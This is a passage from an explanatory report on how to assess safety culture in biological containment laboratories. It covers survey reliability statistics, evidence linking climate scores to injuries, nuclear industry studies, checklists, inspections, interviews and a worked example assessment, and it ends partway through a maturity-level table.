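Suppose a scale has three statements, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.3. The total has a variance of 4.8, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/4.8) = 0.56, which is too low. The assessor then adds a near copy of each statement, such as "Safety matters to my supervisor" beside "My supervisor cares about safety". If each copy correlates at 0.9 with its original and all other pairs still correlate at 0.3, the total of the six has a variance of 18.6 and alpha rises to 6/5 × (1 − 6/18.6) = 0.81. The scale now passes,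 but the assessor has learned almost nothing new about the laboratory. The two pairs of overlapping statements in the International Working Group's *Management Systems* element would also raise its alpha somewhat. Respondents who tick "agree" for every statement raise alpha too.

Adding statements to a scale also raises alpha, even when no statement repeats another. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear power plants. Alpha was 0.98 for all 60 statements, 0.96 for the 20 on management's commitment to safety and 0.77 for the three on personal responsibility. From these figures, the average correlation between statements works out at a little over 0.5 in both of the smaller scales. The management scale therefore has a higher alpha almost entirely because it is longer.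 An assessor comparing questionnaires should look at the average correlation as well as alpha.

Alpha is also the wrong check for a list of separate problems. The CDC survey's list, for example, includes rushed work and deliberate risk-taking. A laboratory can easily have the first without the second, so a low alpha for that list would not be a fault.

### Structure

A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures only one thing. A ten-statement scale might have five statements about supervisors and five about equipment, with correlations of 0.6 between statements on the same subject and 0.1 between statements on different subjects. Alpha for the whole scale would be 0.83, even though people's views of their supervisor would be only weakly related to their views of the equipment. High ratings of equipment could then hide low ratings of supervision in a single average.

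Exploratory factor analysis would find the two groups. Confirmatory factor analysis would then check how closely those groups reproduce the correlations in other people's answers, because a structure will fit the answers it came from.

Morrow and colleagues split their respondents into two halves at random. An exploratory analysis of one half's answers produced nine factors, including willingness to raise concerns, questioning attitude and training quality. The nine together accounted for 58% of the variance. The researchers then cut the survey from 110 statements to 60, removing statements that many people had skipped or answered with "do not know", that correlated weakly with the rest, or that were very similar to others. They tested the nine factors on the other half of the respondents.

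The model's fit was adequate. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.05, which is good. Its CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 that researchers often want.

Even so, the nine factors were not very distinct. Management commitment correlated at 0.93 with decision-making and at 0.98 with the survey as a whole. Most of the nine scores would therefore give a plant manager much the same information. The exception was personal responsibility, which correlated at no more than 0.48 with any other factor.

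Factor analysis usually needs a few hundred respondents, so a BSL-4 unit with 30 staff cannot run its own. It has to use a scale already tested on similar people, without changing the wording. For laboratories, the candidates are Mareedu's scale and Jung and Meyer's model, though the factors in both might differ among high-containment staff.

### Agreement within a team

A team average describes a shared climate only if the team's members more or less share it. The usual index of agreement is r_wg, which compares the spread of the team's answers with the spread that random ticking would produce:

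r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the team's answers to one statement and σ² is the variance of random answers. If random answers fall equally often on each point of a five-point scale, σ² is 2. An r_wg of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the answers are as scattered as random ones. Researchers often ask for an r_wg of at least 0.70 before they use a team average.

If eight technicians all answer 3 to "My supervisor stops unsafe work", s² is 0 and r_wg is 1. If four people in another team of eight answer 1 and four answer 5, the average is again 3, but s² is 32/7, or 4.6, and r_wg is 1 − 4.6/2 = −1.3, which researchers usually report as 0. The second team's supervisor may protect the day shift and ignore the night shift, or may be strict with students and lenient with senior scientists. An assessor who reported only the average for each team would miss the second team's more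 urgent problem.

A low r_wg is therefore itself a finding. The assessor should report the spread of answers instead of the average, and ask what people who gave similar answers have in common. In a small team, the assessor has to discuss this with the whole group together, because breaking the answers down by shift or job would identify people.

The choice of σ² matters because staff seldom use the bottom of the scale. If four people answer 4 and four answer 5, s² is 0.29 and r_wg is 0.86. But if hardly anyone in the institution goes below 3, a fairer comparison is random ticking among 3, 4 and 5, which has a variance of 0.67 and lowers r_wg to 0.57. Part of the apparent agreement came from the general habit of giving favourable answers. It is safest to report both figures.

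### Differences between teams

Agreement within teams does not show that the teams differ from one another. If everyone in an institute answers 4, every team agrees perfectly, and the climate belongs to the institute as a whole. The intraclass correlations, ICC(1) and ICC(2), compare the variation between teams with the variation inside them. Both use two figures from an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between groups. The between-team mean square (MSB) grows as the team averages spread apart, and the within-team mean square (MSW) reflects the ordinary spread among colleagues. For teams of k people:

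ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ MSB

If MSB is 3, MSW is 1 and each team has ten members, ICC(1) is 2/12, or 0.17, and ICC(2) is 2/3, or 0.67.

ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that team membership accounts for. A value of 0.17, or about a sixth, is enough to justify treating climate as a property of teams. ICC(2) is the reliability of the team averages, or how similar they would be if the assessor surveyed ten other people from each team. The usual minimum is again 0.70. At 0.67 the assessor can report that teams differ, but should not rank them or single out the lowest for special measures.

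ICC(2) depends heavily on team size. With the same ICC(1) of 0.17, averages for teams of five have a reliability of only 0.50, and teams need about twelve members to reach 0.70. Many high-containment teams have fewer than twelve members, so comparisons between them will be unreliable even with a good questionnaire and full participation.

In the nuclear survey, by contrast, the groups were large and the differences between them small. The published F statistic for the overall score (MSB ÷ MSW) is 3.71, so ICC(2), which equals 1 − 1/F, is 0.73. With about 46 respondents per plant, ICC(1) is only 0.06. Knowing where someone worked would barely help predict their answers, but the plant averages were fairly reliable because each combined so many people's answers.

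The same arithmetic gives 0.80 for management commitment, 0.42 for training quality and 0.30 for personal responsibility. Morrow and colleagues report that four of the nine factors passed 0.70, but only management commitment does with this formula, so they presumably calculated ICC(2) a little differently. By either calculation, most of the nine scores were too unreliable to compare plants.

### Whether scores go with accidents

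A score can pass all of these checks and still measure general morale. To test whether it is related to safety, researchers compare it with injuries. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. The main evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 studies in factories, mines, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) sorted studies by whether the injuries happened before or after the survey.

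| Meta-analysis | What it related | Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | One person's climate score and accidents or injuries | 27 samples, 27,639 people | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's climate score and accidents or injuries | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Past injuries and one person's climate score | 32 samples, 16,011 people | −0.16 |
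| Beus and colleagues | Past injuries and a group's climate score | 10 samples, 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate score and later injuries | 11 samples, about 450 groups | −0.24 |

These figures include a correction for unreliable measurement, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. For individuals, Christian and colleagues observed a correlation of −0.11, which becomes −0.14 with typical reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.78. The corrected figure estimates the correlation for a perfect questionnaire, so it will be slightly weaker for a real one.

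None of these correlations is strong enough to forecast accidents at a particular workplace. With a correlation of −0.39, a group whose climate score is in the better half would also have an injury rate in the better half about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure falls to 58% at −0.24 and 54% at −0.14. These estimates assume that both measures follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of injuries. A regulator could use survey scores to decide which of 200 laboratories to inspect first, but a good score would be too weak as evidence for a biosafety officer to conclude that a particular laboratory is safe.

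The link between climate scores and accidents is stronger for groups than for individuals, which supports measuring climate by team. Christian and colleagues suggest that a perception has more influence when coworkers share it. Beus and colleagues favour a similar explanation but cannot rule out a statistical one, that injuries are so rare that most individuals have none, while group totals vary enough to show a pattern.

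Climate correlates much more strongly with what people do than with whether they get hurt. Christian and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between climate and safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment, for both individuals and groups. In their model, a good climate increases people's safety knowledge and motivation, which improve behaviour, and better behaviour reduces accidents. The effect weakens at each step, and the last depends heavily on luck, since most people who work without gloves on a given day come to no harm.

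Perceived management commitment was the only aspect of group climate that consistently predicted later injuries in Beus and colleagues' data, with a correlation of −0.30 across ten samples. Safety procedures and safety communication had correlations of +0.19, meaning better scores went with more injuries, but these came from only four small samples and could well be chance. A laboratory with room for only a few questions should ask about management commitment.

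### Injuries that change opinions

Most of this research is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers collected all their data at one time. In a typical study, employees rate the current safety climate and report whether they had an accident in the past year. Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled followed workplaces over time.

This design can overstate how well climate predicts accidents. An injury may lower the score by making people think worse of their employer. Someone who is generally unhappy at work may give low ratings and also remember more mishaps, so unhappiness alone can create a correlation between the two. Dangerous work can also produce both injuries and complaints, whatever management does.

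In a Korean survey by Min and colleagues, the odds of having had an injury in the past 12 months were 2.2 times as high among people who described an unfavourable climate as among the rest, after adjustment for sex, income, working hours and other factors. But only 77 of the 5,512 people reported an injury. About 38 of them described an unfavourable climate, compared with about 26 if injuries and opinions were unrelated. Almost all of that difference would disappear if a dozen injured people had come to think badly of their workplace after their accident. The survey also linked labour unions and workplace safety organisations to more injuries. These are unlikely to cause accidents, so hazardous workplaces are probably more likely to have them. Cause and effect could be similarly confused in the climate result.

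Researchers still use this design. For *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries*, Shabani, Moen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 321 production workers in Tanzania to relate safety climate to injuries. Such studies can show that injured people see their workplace differently from uninjured people, but not that the survey would have predicted the injuries.

Beus and colleagues argue that researchers had been misreading these studies. If the injuries came first, the correlation measures the effect of injuries on climate, even when the study describes it the other way round. They found a correlation of −0.29 between past injuries and a group's climate, and −0.24 between climate and later injuries. They call the difference very small, and with so few groups it could be chance. A poor climate probably leads to injuries, which then make the climate worse.

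On average, better survey scores went with fewer later injuries, but the link varied widely. After allowing for chance, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the workplace and the method. The link was also weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. These periods averaged about nine months, so a survey that is several years old has little value as a warning.

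The review found only one study of individuals that measured climate before the injuries, and it covered 49 people. There is therefore almost no prospective evidence to compare with the cross-sectional result for individuals.

A comparison by Christian and colleagues goes against the idea that same-person studies exaggerate the link between climate and injuries. The link was stronger when injuries came from medical and official records than when workers reported their own (−0.20 against −0.13 for individuals, and −0.42 against −0.21 for groups). The researchers suggest that people under-report their own injuries, which would weaken the link. However, neither difference was statistically significant, and the group comparison includes only two self-report samples. Official records also do not solve the problem of timing, because the recorded injuries may have happened before the survey.

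A questionnaire can also inflate the correlation between climate scores and accidents by including questions that don't measure climate. Beus and colleagues had four experts read 29 climate questionnaires and mark questions that did not concern an organisation's safety policies, procedures or practices. The most common were questions about how dangerous the job is, which appeared in half of the questionnaires that had at least one marked question. A technician who handles Ebola virus can truthfully call her work dangerous even in a well-run laboratory. Dangerous jobs also cause more injuries, so these questions strengthen the correlation without measuring climate better. In three small samples, past injuries correlated with ratings of job risk at −0.47, compared with −0.29 for climate as a whole. A laboratory should ask about the danger of the work separately and leave the answers out of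 the climate score.

Researchers disagree about whether a questionnaire should be general or specific to an industry (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes*, 2019). Keiser and Payne (2018) compared five context-specific questionnaires with a general one in a study of laboratory safety and concluded that specific questions help most where safety is less prominent in people's minds. A BSL-4 team is already aware of the danger, so a general questionnaire might be enough. Specific questions would be more useful for people who work with a weakened strain that everyone considers harmless, or who train AI models in an office.

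### The nuclear plants

Nuclear power offers a better test than most industries because plants must report so much about their own performance. An earlier review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had found that evidence that safety culture affects safe operation was easier to obtain for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and for the industry body that owns the survey data, looked for such evidence at nuclear plants. The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site between June and August 2010, and 48% replied. The researchers compared each plant's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows eight of these measures. For every measure, a higher figure is worse.

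| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
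| Rate of human errors | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Plants with better scores generally performed better, and the correlations are about as strong as those for injuries in other industries. The most instructive result for an assessor is the accident rate in the last row, which counts injuries that led to missed work, restricted duties or death. It is the most common measure in research on safety climate, but it had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. The survey concerned nuclear safety, and a plant can be careful with its reactor while its staff still slip on wet floors. Similarly, a biosafety survey should not be expected to predict back injuries and cuts from broken glass, though these may be the only accidents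 a laboratory has in large enough numbers to analyze.

Personal responsibility was again the exception. Responses to statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the scores were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Nearly everyone claims to be responsible, at good and bad plants alike, which is another reason to leave out the International Working Group's statements about scientists' own convictions.

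Complaints to the regulator fell as scores rose, especially scores for questioning attitude, where the correlation was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Staff who trust their own plant to deal with a problem have less reason to complain to the regulator. A high number of internal near-miss reports, however, is usually a good sign, so an assessor has to know whom staff were reporting to before deciding whether a high count is good or bad.

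The researchers also used all nine factors together to explain each measure of performance. For most of the 2010 measures, the factors accounted for between 10% and 43% of the differences between plants after the standard adjustment for chance, and between 23% and 52% before it. The adjustment matters because nine overlapping factors can explain a fair amount by chance when there are only 63 plants. When the analysis took the other factors into account, plants that scored higher on putting safety first received more complaints, although the simple correlation was negative. Such reversals are typical when factors overlap heavily, so this analysis is not a sound basis for deciding which factor to improve.

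Timing is also a weakness. The 2010 performance figures cover the whole year, so some of the shutdowns and inspection findings came before the survey and may have influenced the answers. The 2011 figures avoid this, but a plant that had trouble in 2010 was probably more likely to have trouble in 2011 whatever its staff thought. To separate the effect of culture from that of persistent problems, researchers would have to repeat the survey over several years and account for earlier performance. Morrow and colleagues recommend repeated surveys and do not claim that culture caused the differences.

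Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), writing for the nuclear industry, were less careful when they cited this study and both meta-analyses as evidence that "as safety culture improves, so does safety performance". The studies mostly compared different workplaces or different people, and found that those with better scores tended to have better safety records. They did not test whether raising a workplace's score reduces accidents, which is what a manager paying for a culture programme would want to know.

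The nuclear study did not produce a passing score either. Morrow and colleagues note that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, and that researchers disagree about whether one is possible. The nuclear industry, though the best studied, therefore has no equivalent of the biosafety questionnaire's red, yellow and green bands.

### The missing evidence for laboratories

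The standard research on biological laboratories does not include this kind of test. Mareedu and Jung and Meyer validated their questionnaires by analysing the structure of the answers, not by comparing scores with exposures or infections. Christian and colleagues included a 2008 survey of 920 people in university laboratories in their pooled analysis, but it related climate to how actively people said they took part in safety, not to accidents. A study that follows biological laboratories from a climate score to later exposures or infections may exist, but it is not part of the standard evidence. Until one is, the claim that a low biosafety score predicts infections is an extrapolation from factories, power plants and hospitals.

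Hospitals are probably the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Neal and Griffin (2006) followed groups of hospital staff over five years. According to Morrow and colleagues, the study found that a better group climate led to more motivation and then to safer behaviour, which predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate itself did not predict the following year's accidents.

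A proper test in laboratories would be difficult because researchers would need about 130 teams to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. An institution with ten teams could detect only a correlation stronger than about −0.63, far stronger than any in the meta-analyses. It therefore can't reliably tell whether its survey works by comparing the scores with its own accident log.

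Reporting is an even bigger obstacle than numbers. Teams with a good climate are likely to report more of their exposures, so a study could link good climates to more incidents. Researchers would need an outcome that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as routine blood tests for antibodies, or electronic records of doors left open and airflow alarms.

Behaviour is a quicker check on a survey score than injuries are. It is also much more closely linked to climate, and observers can see plenty of it even in a year when nobody falls ill. A laboratory could compare its teams' scores with trained observers' records of gloves, waste and spills, provided the observers have not seen the scores.

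## Inspections, interviews and independent assessments

A questionnaire collects only what staff can and will report. To find out what they do, an assessor has to read files, inspect rooms, watch people work and talk to them. These methods take far more time than a survey, and the quickest are also the easiest for a badly run laboratory to pass.

### Reading the files

An assessor can review documents without disturbing staff. Policies are usually the least useful documents because staff may not follow them. The Chicago laboratory's policy, for example, required gloves. Records that staff produce as they work, such as attendance lists and repair requests, are better evidence.

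The corrective actions are often the most informative part of an incident log. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) includes four events from April and May at the university's high-containment building. An employee caught a finger between a monkey cage and a wall, a mouse bit someone during training, a glove on a BSL-4 suit tore, and BSL-4 staff had a near miss. Each time, the university responded by retraining staff on an existing policy or procedure. Retraining may have been the right response to the mouse bite, but it is a less obvious response to a torn glove, which may simply have been old. An organisation that retrains people after almost every incident probably assumes that the person was the cause. Four brief entries are too few to conclude that Boston University assumes this, and the university deserves credit for publishing them.

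Files can also mislead. A signature on a daily pressure log may mean that a technician read the gauge every morning, or that she filled in the whole week on Friday. Readings that never vary are a reason to suspect that the log was filled in afterward.

### The European checklist

An inspector with a checklist can cover a whole building in a day or two and compare it with others. *Integrated European Checklist for Laboratory Biorisk Management* (Lloyd, Ippolito and colleagues, 2015) is the most detailed public checklist for high-containment work. Its items range from door signs to waste treatment, and 29 BSL-3 and six BSL-4 laboratories agreed on them. Each item is mandatory, optional or unnecessary, depending on the type of laboratory.

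The biosafety officer at each of the 32 facilities in *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* completed and signed the checklist. For some of the checklist's headings, the table shows how many facilities met every item.

| Heading | BSL-3 (25 facilities) | BSL-4 (7 facilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling infectious material | 22 | 7 |
| Containment perimeter | 22 | 7 |
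| Standard microbiological practices | 18 | 7 |
| Recruitment, competence and training | 13 | 7 |
| Personal protective equipment | 12 | 1 |
| Commissioning and decommissioning | 10 | 4 |
| Maintenance and calibration | 8 | 4 |
| Emergency plans and responses | 7 | 4 |

The study's text lists the containment perimeter among the weakest headings, with only 11 facilities fully meeting it, but its table gives 29. The lower figure is presumably a mistake.

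The weakest area was preparation for emergencies that involve outsiders. Twenty-two of the 32 facilities did not include outside emergency responders in their exercises, and 21 had never simulated taking an injured person to hospital. Twenty-seven had no protective suits for an outside rescue team. Many facilities also had no plan for decommissioning (closing a laboratory and making it safe). The study gives their number as 16 in one place and 19 in another.

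The scoring makes these gaps look small. The researchers divided the number of items a facility met by the number that applied, and coloured scores of 70% or more green. A BSL-3 laboratory that never practised with outside responders, rehearsed moving a casualty or trained for a natural disaster, but met the other 22 of its 25 emergency items, would score 88% and be green.

Working practices scored highest, and those scores may be accurate, but nobody visited to check. A biosafety officer knows whether the fire brigade has ever taken part in an exercise, but it is much harder to know whether colleagues handle infectious material properly day to day. The officer is also partly responsible for how they handle it, and so may rate it too generously. Lloyd and colleagues recommend an independent review every three to five years.

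Most items on the list also concern what a laboratory has, such as one calling for changing areas that separate personal from laboratory clothing. The Tulane primate centre could truthfully have marked that item as met while staff were entering the laboratory without the right clothing. Checklists are a good way to find a missing shower or an untested alarm, but a poor way to find out how staff habitually behave.

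### ISO 35001

ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019, is the international standard for managing biorisk, a term that covers theft and misuse as well as accidents. An organisation that follows it must assess its own risks, set a policy, assign clear responsibilities, train staff and control the work, but the standard does not prescribe particular equipment. The organisation must then audit itself, have its top managers review the results, and correct any problems. The Public Health Agency of Canada recommends the same "plan-do-check-act" cycle for biosafety programmes. An earlier European agreement, CWA 15793, served much the same purpose, and Lloyd and colleagues advise laboratories to use it together with their checklist.

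An auditor can test the cycle of finding and fixing problems by following individual cases. She might pick an airflow alarm that failed its test last year and ask for the repair record, the name of whoever checked that the repair worked, and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed it. If most cases stop at "retraining scheduled", the lab is largely recording problems without correcting them. Managers' decisions about expensive repairs are the audit's most direct evidence of safety culture, because managers had to weigh safety against other goals.

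An auditor can follow only cases that someone recorded. If staff never report near misses, the auditor has none to trace, and the organisation may appear to have closed every case on time.

### What government inspectors look for

Unlike consultants, government inspectors can arrive uninvited and stop the work. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Policy on Compliance Monitoring, Verification and Regulatory Risk-Based Activities* explains how the agency decides where to inspect. Its inspectors consider a laboratory's record, the complexity of its work, how many sites one biosafety officer covers, and new threats such as a pandemic. They treat a facility with a "culture of safety" as a lower risk. The evidence the agency gives for judging this is largely paperwork, such as the research oversight plan a facility submits with its licence application. An incomplete plan is a fair warning sign,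 but a complete one proves little because one competent safety officer can write it alone.

The agency usually gives at least a week's notice so that the key people are present, and admits that a laboratory may change its practices for the visit. Unannounced visits give a truer picture, but the people who could answer questions may be away. Inspectors also choose some lower-risk sites at random. This is a good idea because an agency that visits only sites it already suspects cannot tell whether its suspicions are well founded.

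The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Analysis of Risk Group 3 Term Inspections* (2020) reports 63 inspection visits to organisations licensed for Risk Group 3 pathogens between June 2016 and June 2019. Inspectors found 404 deficiencies, nine of them major, and six facilities had none. Many deficiencies concerned new legal requirements, and licence holders had interpreted one rule in several ways. A count of deficiencies therefore partly measures how new and clear the rules are.

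The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run together, carried out 196 inspections in 2024 of the 230 organisations registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. It inspects BSL-4 laboratories every year. A month or two before an announced visit, the lead inspector asks the laboratory for documents and people to interview. Laboratories are told about "unannounced" visits the day before or the same day.

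The Federal Select Agent Program's inspection checklists are public, and the programme suggests that laboratories use them for their own inspections. Many items concern written plans. For example, on the *Inspection Checklist for ABSL-3 Ag Laboratories*, which covers work with infected farm animals, inspectors mark yes, no or "N/A" beside a statement about the waste procedures in the laboratory's plan. A laboratory could get a yes on that item even if its staff did not follow the procedures.

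The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* reports that inspectors recorded 3,447 departures from the regulations from 2019 to 2023. The largest group, 1,511, concerned biosafety. Inspectors rated 75% of all departures as low severity, meaning that they were unlikely to pose an immediate threat but "degrade the culture of safety and security". So the programme treats small lapses as evidence about culture, though it does not sort them by what they have in common.

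The repeated departures, of which there were only 119 in five years, are more informative because they show what an organisation did after an inspector had told it about a problem. Of the 407 departures about training, 42 (about 10%) were repeats, compared with 37 of the 1,511 about biosafety (2.4%). A laboratory can usually fix a faulty cabinet once, but keeping everyone's training up to date takes constant attention from managers and is easy to neglect, as in Chicago.

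The figures don't show that surprise visits uncover much more than planned ones. In 2019, when 48% of visits were unannounced, inspectors found an average of 4.2 departures per visit. The average was 3.3 in 2021, when the programme announced all its visits, and 3.1 in 2023, when 41% were unannounced. Other things changed over those years, and laboratories may have improved, so comparing both kinds of visit within one year would be a better test. Advance notice may make little difference because much of an inspection concerns plans, records and equipment, which a laboratory can't fix in a week.

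### The NIH draft policy

The biosafety rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, have for decades applied only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover laboratory research with any biohazard that may endanger human health. The policy would bind every institution that receives NIH money, even for projects that NIH doesn't fund. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version appears.

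CITI Program (2026), a training provider, lists the main duties. An institution would need NIH to approve a written assurance that it complies, renewed at least every four years. Institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 work would have to appoint a biosafety officer. They would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. According to *NIH Wants to Retire the Rulebook Biology Has Used Since 1976* (2026), an article by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, the officer would also have to check periodically that laboratories keep to the conditions of their approval.

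The table of main changes in NIH (2026) includes no duty to assess safety culture. But the draft would require institutions to publish all their incident reports, including minor ones that NIH does not need to see, and these would give anyone assessing safety culture a great deal of raw material. Institutions already have to publish the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025.

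NIH's (2026) draft incident form has spaces for the training of those involved, any deviation from procedure, equipment failures and protective clothing. The institution then describes the root cause and its corrective actions, for which NIH's examples are training, protocol changes and more safety equipment. The form has no prompts about workload, whether colleagues took the same shortcut, or whether a supervisor knew. A careful investigator could include all this under "root cause", but a hurried one will probably write that the person did not follow the procedure. Asking how often people had done the same thing before and who knew would fix this.

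Publication could also discourage reporting. The reports would name the principal investigator but not the staff, so a scientist who encourages her team to report everything would have a longer public list of incidents than an equally safe colleague who doesn't. To offset this, NIH proposes a national data centre to which institutions could confidentially report near misses. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless there had been an infection or a release into the environment. In 2010 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, similarly concluded that a national reporting system should be voluntary and open to all laboratory workers, and that limited immunity could encourage them to use it.

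### Watching and talking

Observation is the most direct way to study habits. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Laboratory Inspections* describes scheduling visits during research or teaching, where possible, so that inspectors see people working. A more systematic observer counts the occasions that call for a safe practice and records whether people follow it, for example whether they change their gloves each time they leave a safety cabinet.

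A useful estimate takes many observations. If staff changed gloves on 45 of 50 occasions, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. People also behave better when someone is watching, so the real rate is probably lower. Observers can reduce this effect by visiting often enough that staff stop noticing them. In a BSL-4 suite, which visitors need weeks of training to enter, observers may have to watch through a window or by camera. Staff will resent being recorded if they suspect that managers will use the recordings against them. Rare tasks, which may be the most dangerous, will usually happen when no observer is there.

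Interviews can uncover the reasons for what an observer sees. General questions such as "Is safety a priority here?" produce the same favourable answers as a survey. Interviewers should instead ask people to describe the last time something went wrong, who heard about it and what happened next. They should ask supervisors and technicians about the same event, since the differences between their accounts are often the most useful result.

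Interviews mostly fail because of who takes part. If managers pick the interviewees, or if everyone knows a month ahead who will be interviewed, the assessor may hear rehearsed answers. The assessor should choose the names from the staff list instead. Interviewers also hear what they expect to hear, so it helps to have two at each interview.

In a focus group, six or eight people discuss such questions together, and the assessor can see what they take for granted. If one technician mentions reusing respirators and nobody looks surprised, the group probably considers it normal, which would be harder to learn from individual interviews. But participants can't speak confidentially. Supervisors need a separate session, because few technicians will contradict the person who writes their appraisal.

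### How the nuclear industry assesses culture

Nuclear regulators went further than biological regulators by describing what they were looking for. In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement naming nine traits of a positive safety culture, including leaders' values and actions, how an organisation identifies and resolves problems, an environment in which people can raise concerns, and a questioning attitude. The statement sets expectations but is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a plant for lacking one of these traits.

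Inspectors can look for patterns in ordinary findings. When NRC inspectors find a fault at a plant, they also record what kind of behaviour contributed to it, such as poor decision-making or incomplete procedures. Several unrelated faults with the same contributing behaviour suggest a wider problem. Biosafety officers could easily do the same by adding a column to their inspection records. If a plant's performance gets bad enough, the NRC expects its owner to commission a safety culture assessment by outsiders, and also carries out its own.

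The IAEA's approach combines five methods: document review, questionnaires, observation, interviews and focus groups. Under its 2016 guidance, assessors should analyse each method's results separately before combining them. Otherwise, a striking interview on the first day can influence how the team interprets everything else. Assessors should also describe the culture before comparing it with a list of desirable traits. An assessor who starts from the list tends to find examples of each trait and miss anything not on it.

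The IAEA requires senior managers to arrange both self-assessments and independent ones. It values self-assessment in its own right because insiders understand things that visitors miss, such as why nobody uses a certain door, and because people are more likely to act on conclusions they reached themselves. But insiders also share the organisation's blind spots. A country can ask the IAEA to add an independent culture assessment to a peer review of one of its plants, and the visitors can then compare their findings with the plant's own. Independence is hard to achieve in small biological laboratories. The Public Health Agency of Canada accepts that in a small organisation a laboratory technician with other duties may serve as the biosafety officer. That technician may then have to inspect their own boss's work.

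### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an institute with 60 staff and two BSL-3 suites scores well on a safety culture survey, and its board wants to know whether to believe the result. The board hires three outsiders: a biosafety officer from another institute, a social scientist and a ventilation engineer.

The assessors first agree on terms in writing. Their report will go to the board as well as the director, so that the director can't quietly shelve it. Nobody else will see their interview notes. If they learn of an immediate danger, they will report it the same day without naming the person who mentioned it. They explain this to each person before the interview.

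They start with the documents. The ventilation log shows that a low-pressure alarm went off 31 times in six months. Staff made one repair request, which the maintenance department closed with "no fault found", and the alarm does not appear in the incident log.

The assessors then spend a week on site. They watch ten work sessions, interview 15 people and hold four focus groups, one each for technicians, scientists, supervisors, and the people who clean, repair equipment and remove waste. During one work session the alarm sounds, and a technician silences it without looking at the pressure gauge. Supervisors are sure that everyone knows to stop work when it sounds. Technicians explain that they lose a day if they stop, because someone has to decontaminate the suite before an engineer can enter. The cleaners do not know what the alarm means.

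The three assessors each write up one part of the evidence alone before comparing notes. They conclude that staff ignore the alarm because reporting it once lost them a day and changed nothing. They then look for evidence against this conclusion and find that a scientist stopped work on one of 31 occasions. They compare the pattern with a list of traits only after this search, and it fits poor resolution of problems better than a lack of personal responsibility. In the survey, 85% of staff had agreed that their colleagues report safety problems. Those staff were probably sincere, since none of them thought of the alarm as a problem.

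The assessors show a draft to staff, who may correct facts but not soften conclusions. In the final report, the assessors describe the pattern, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and note that they saw no night work. They recommend replacing the pressure sensor, finding a quicker way to get an engineer into the suite, and telling staff that nobody will hold a stopped experiment against them. They also arrange to return in a year to count the alarms and repair requests again.

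This would take the assessors about 250 hours, or 31 working days: 40 hours for documents, 40 for observation, 60 for interviews, 30 for focus groups and 80 for analysis and writing. The staff would spend about 50 hours on it. A 16-minute questionnaire, like CDC's, would take the same 60 people 16 hours. An institute could reasonably run the survey every year and the full assessment every three to five years, or sooner after a serious incident.

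### The maturity ladder

Boards often ask for a single verdict at the end of an assessment, and many consultants give them a level on a maturity scale. The American sociologist Ron Westrum classed organisations as pathological if they suppress information, bureaucratic if they file it and generative if they look for it. The psychologists James Reason and Patrick Hudson extended this to five levels, and Hudson and his colleagues used interviews with oil and gas executives to describe each one. The table shows what evidence might place a laboratory at each level.

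| Rung | Attitude to safety | Evidence in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety matters only if someone gets caught | Empty incident log, while staff privately describe accidents and blame for those who reported them |
| Reactive | Managers act after an accident | New rules and spending that date from just after each incident |
| Calculative | The organisation has systems for everything | Complete files and training records that nobody outside the safety office uses |
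| Proactive | People look for problems before they cause harm | Many near-miss reports, with repairs and redesigned tasks that followed from them |
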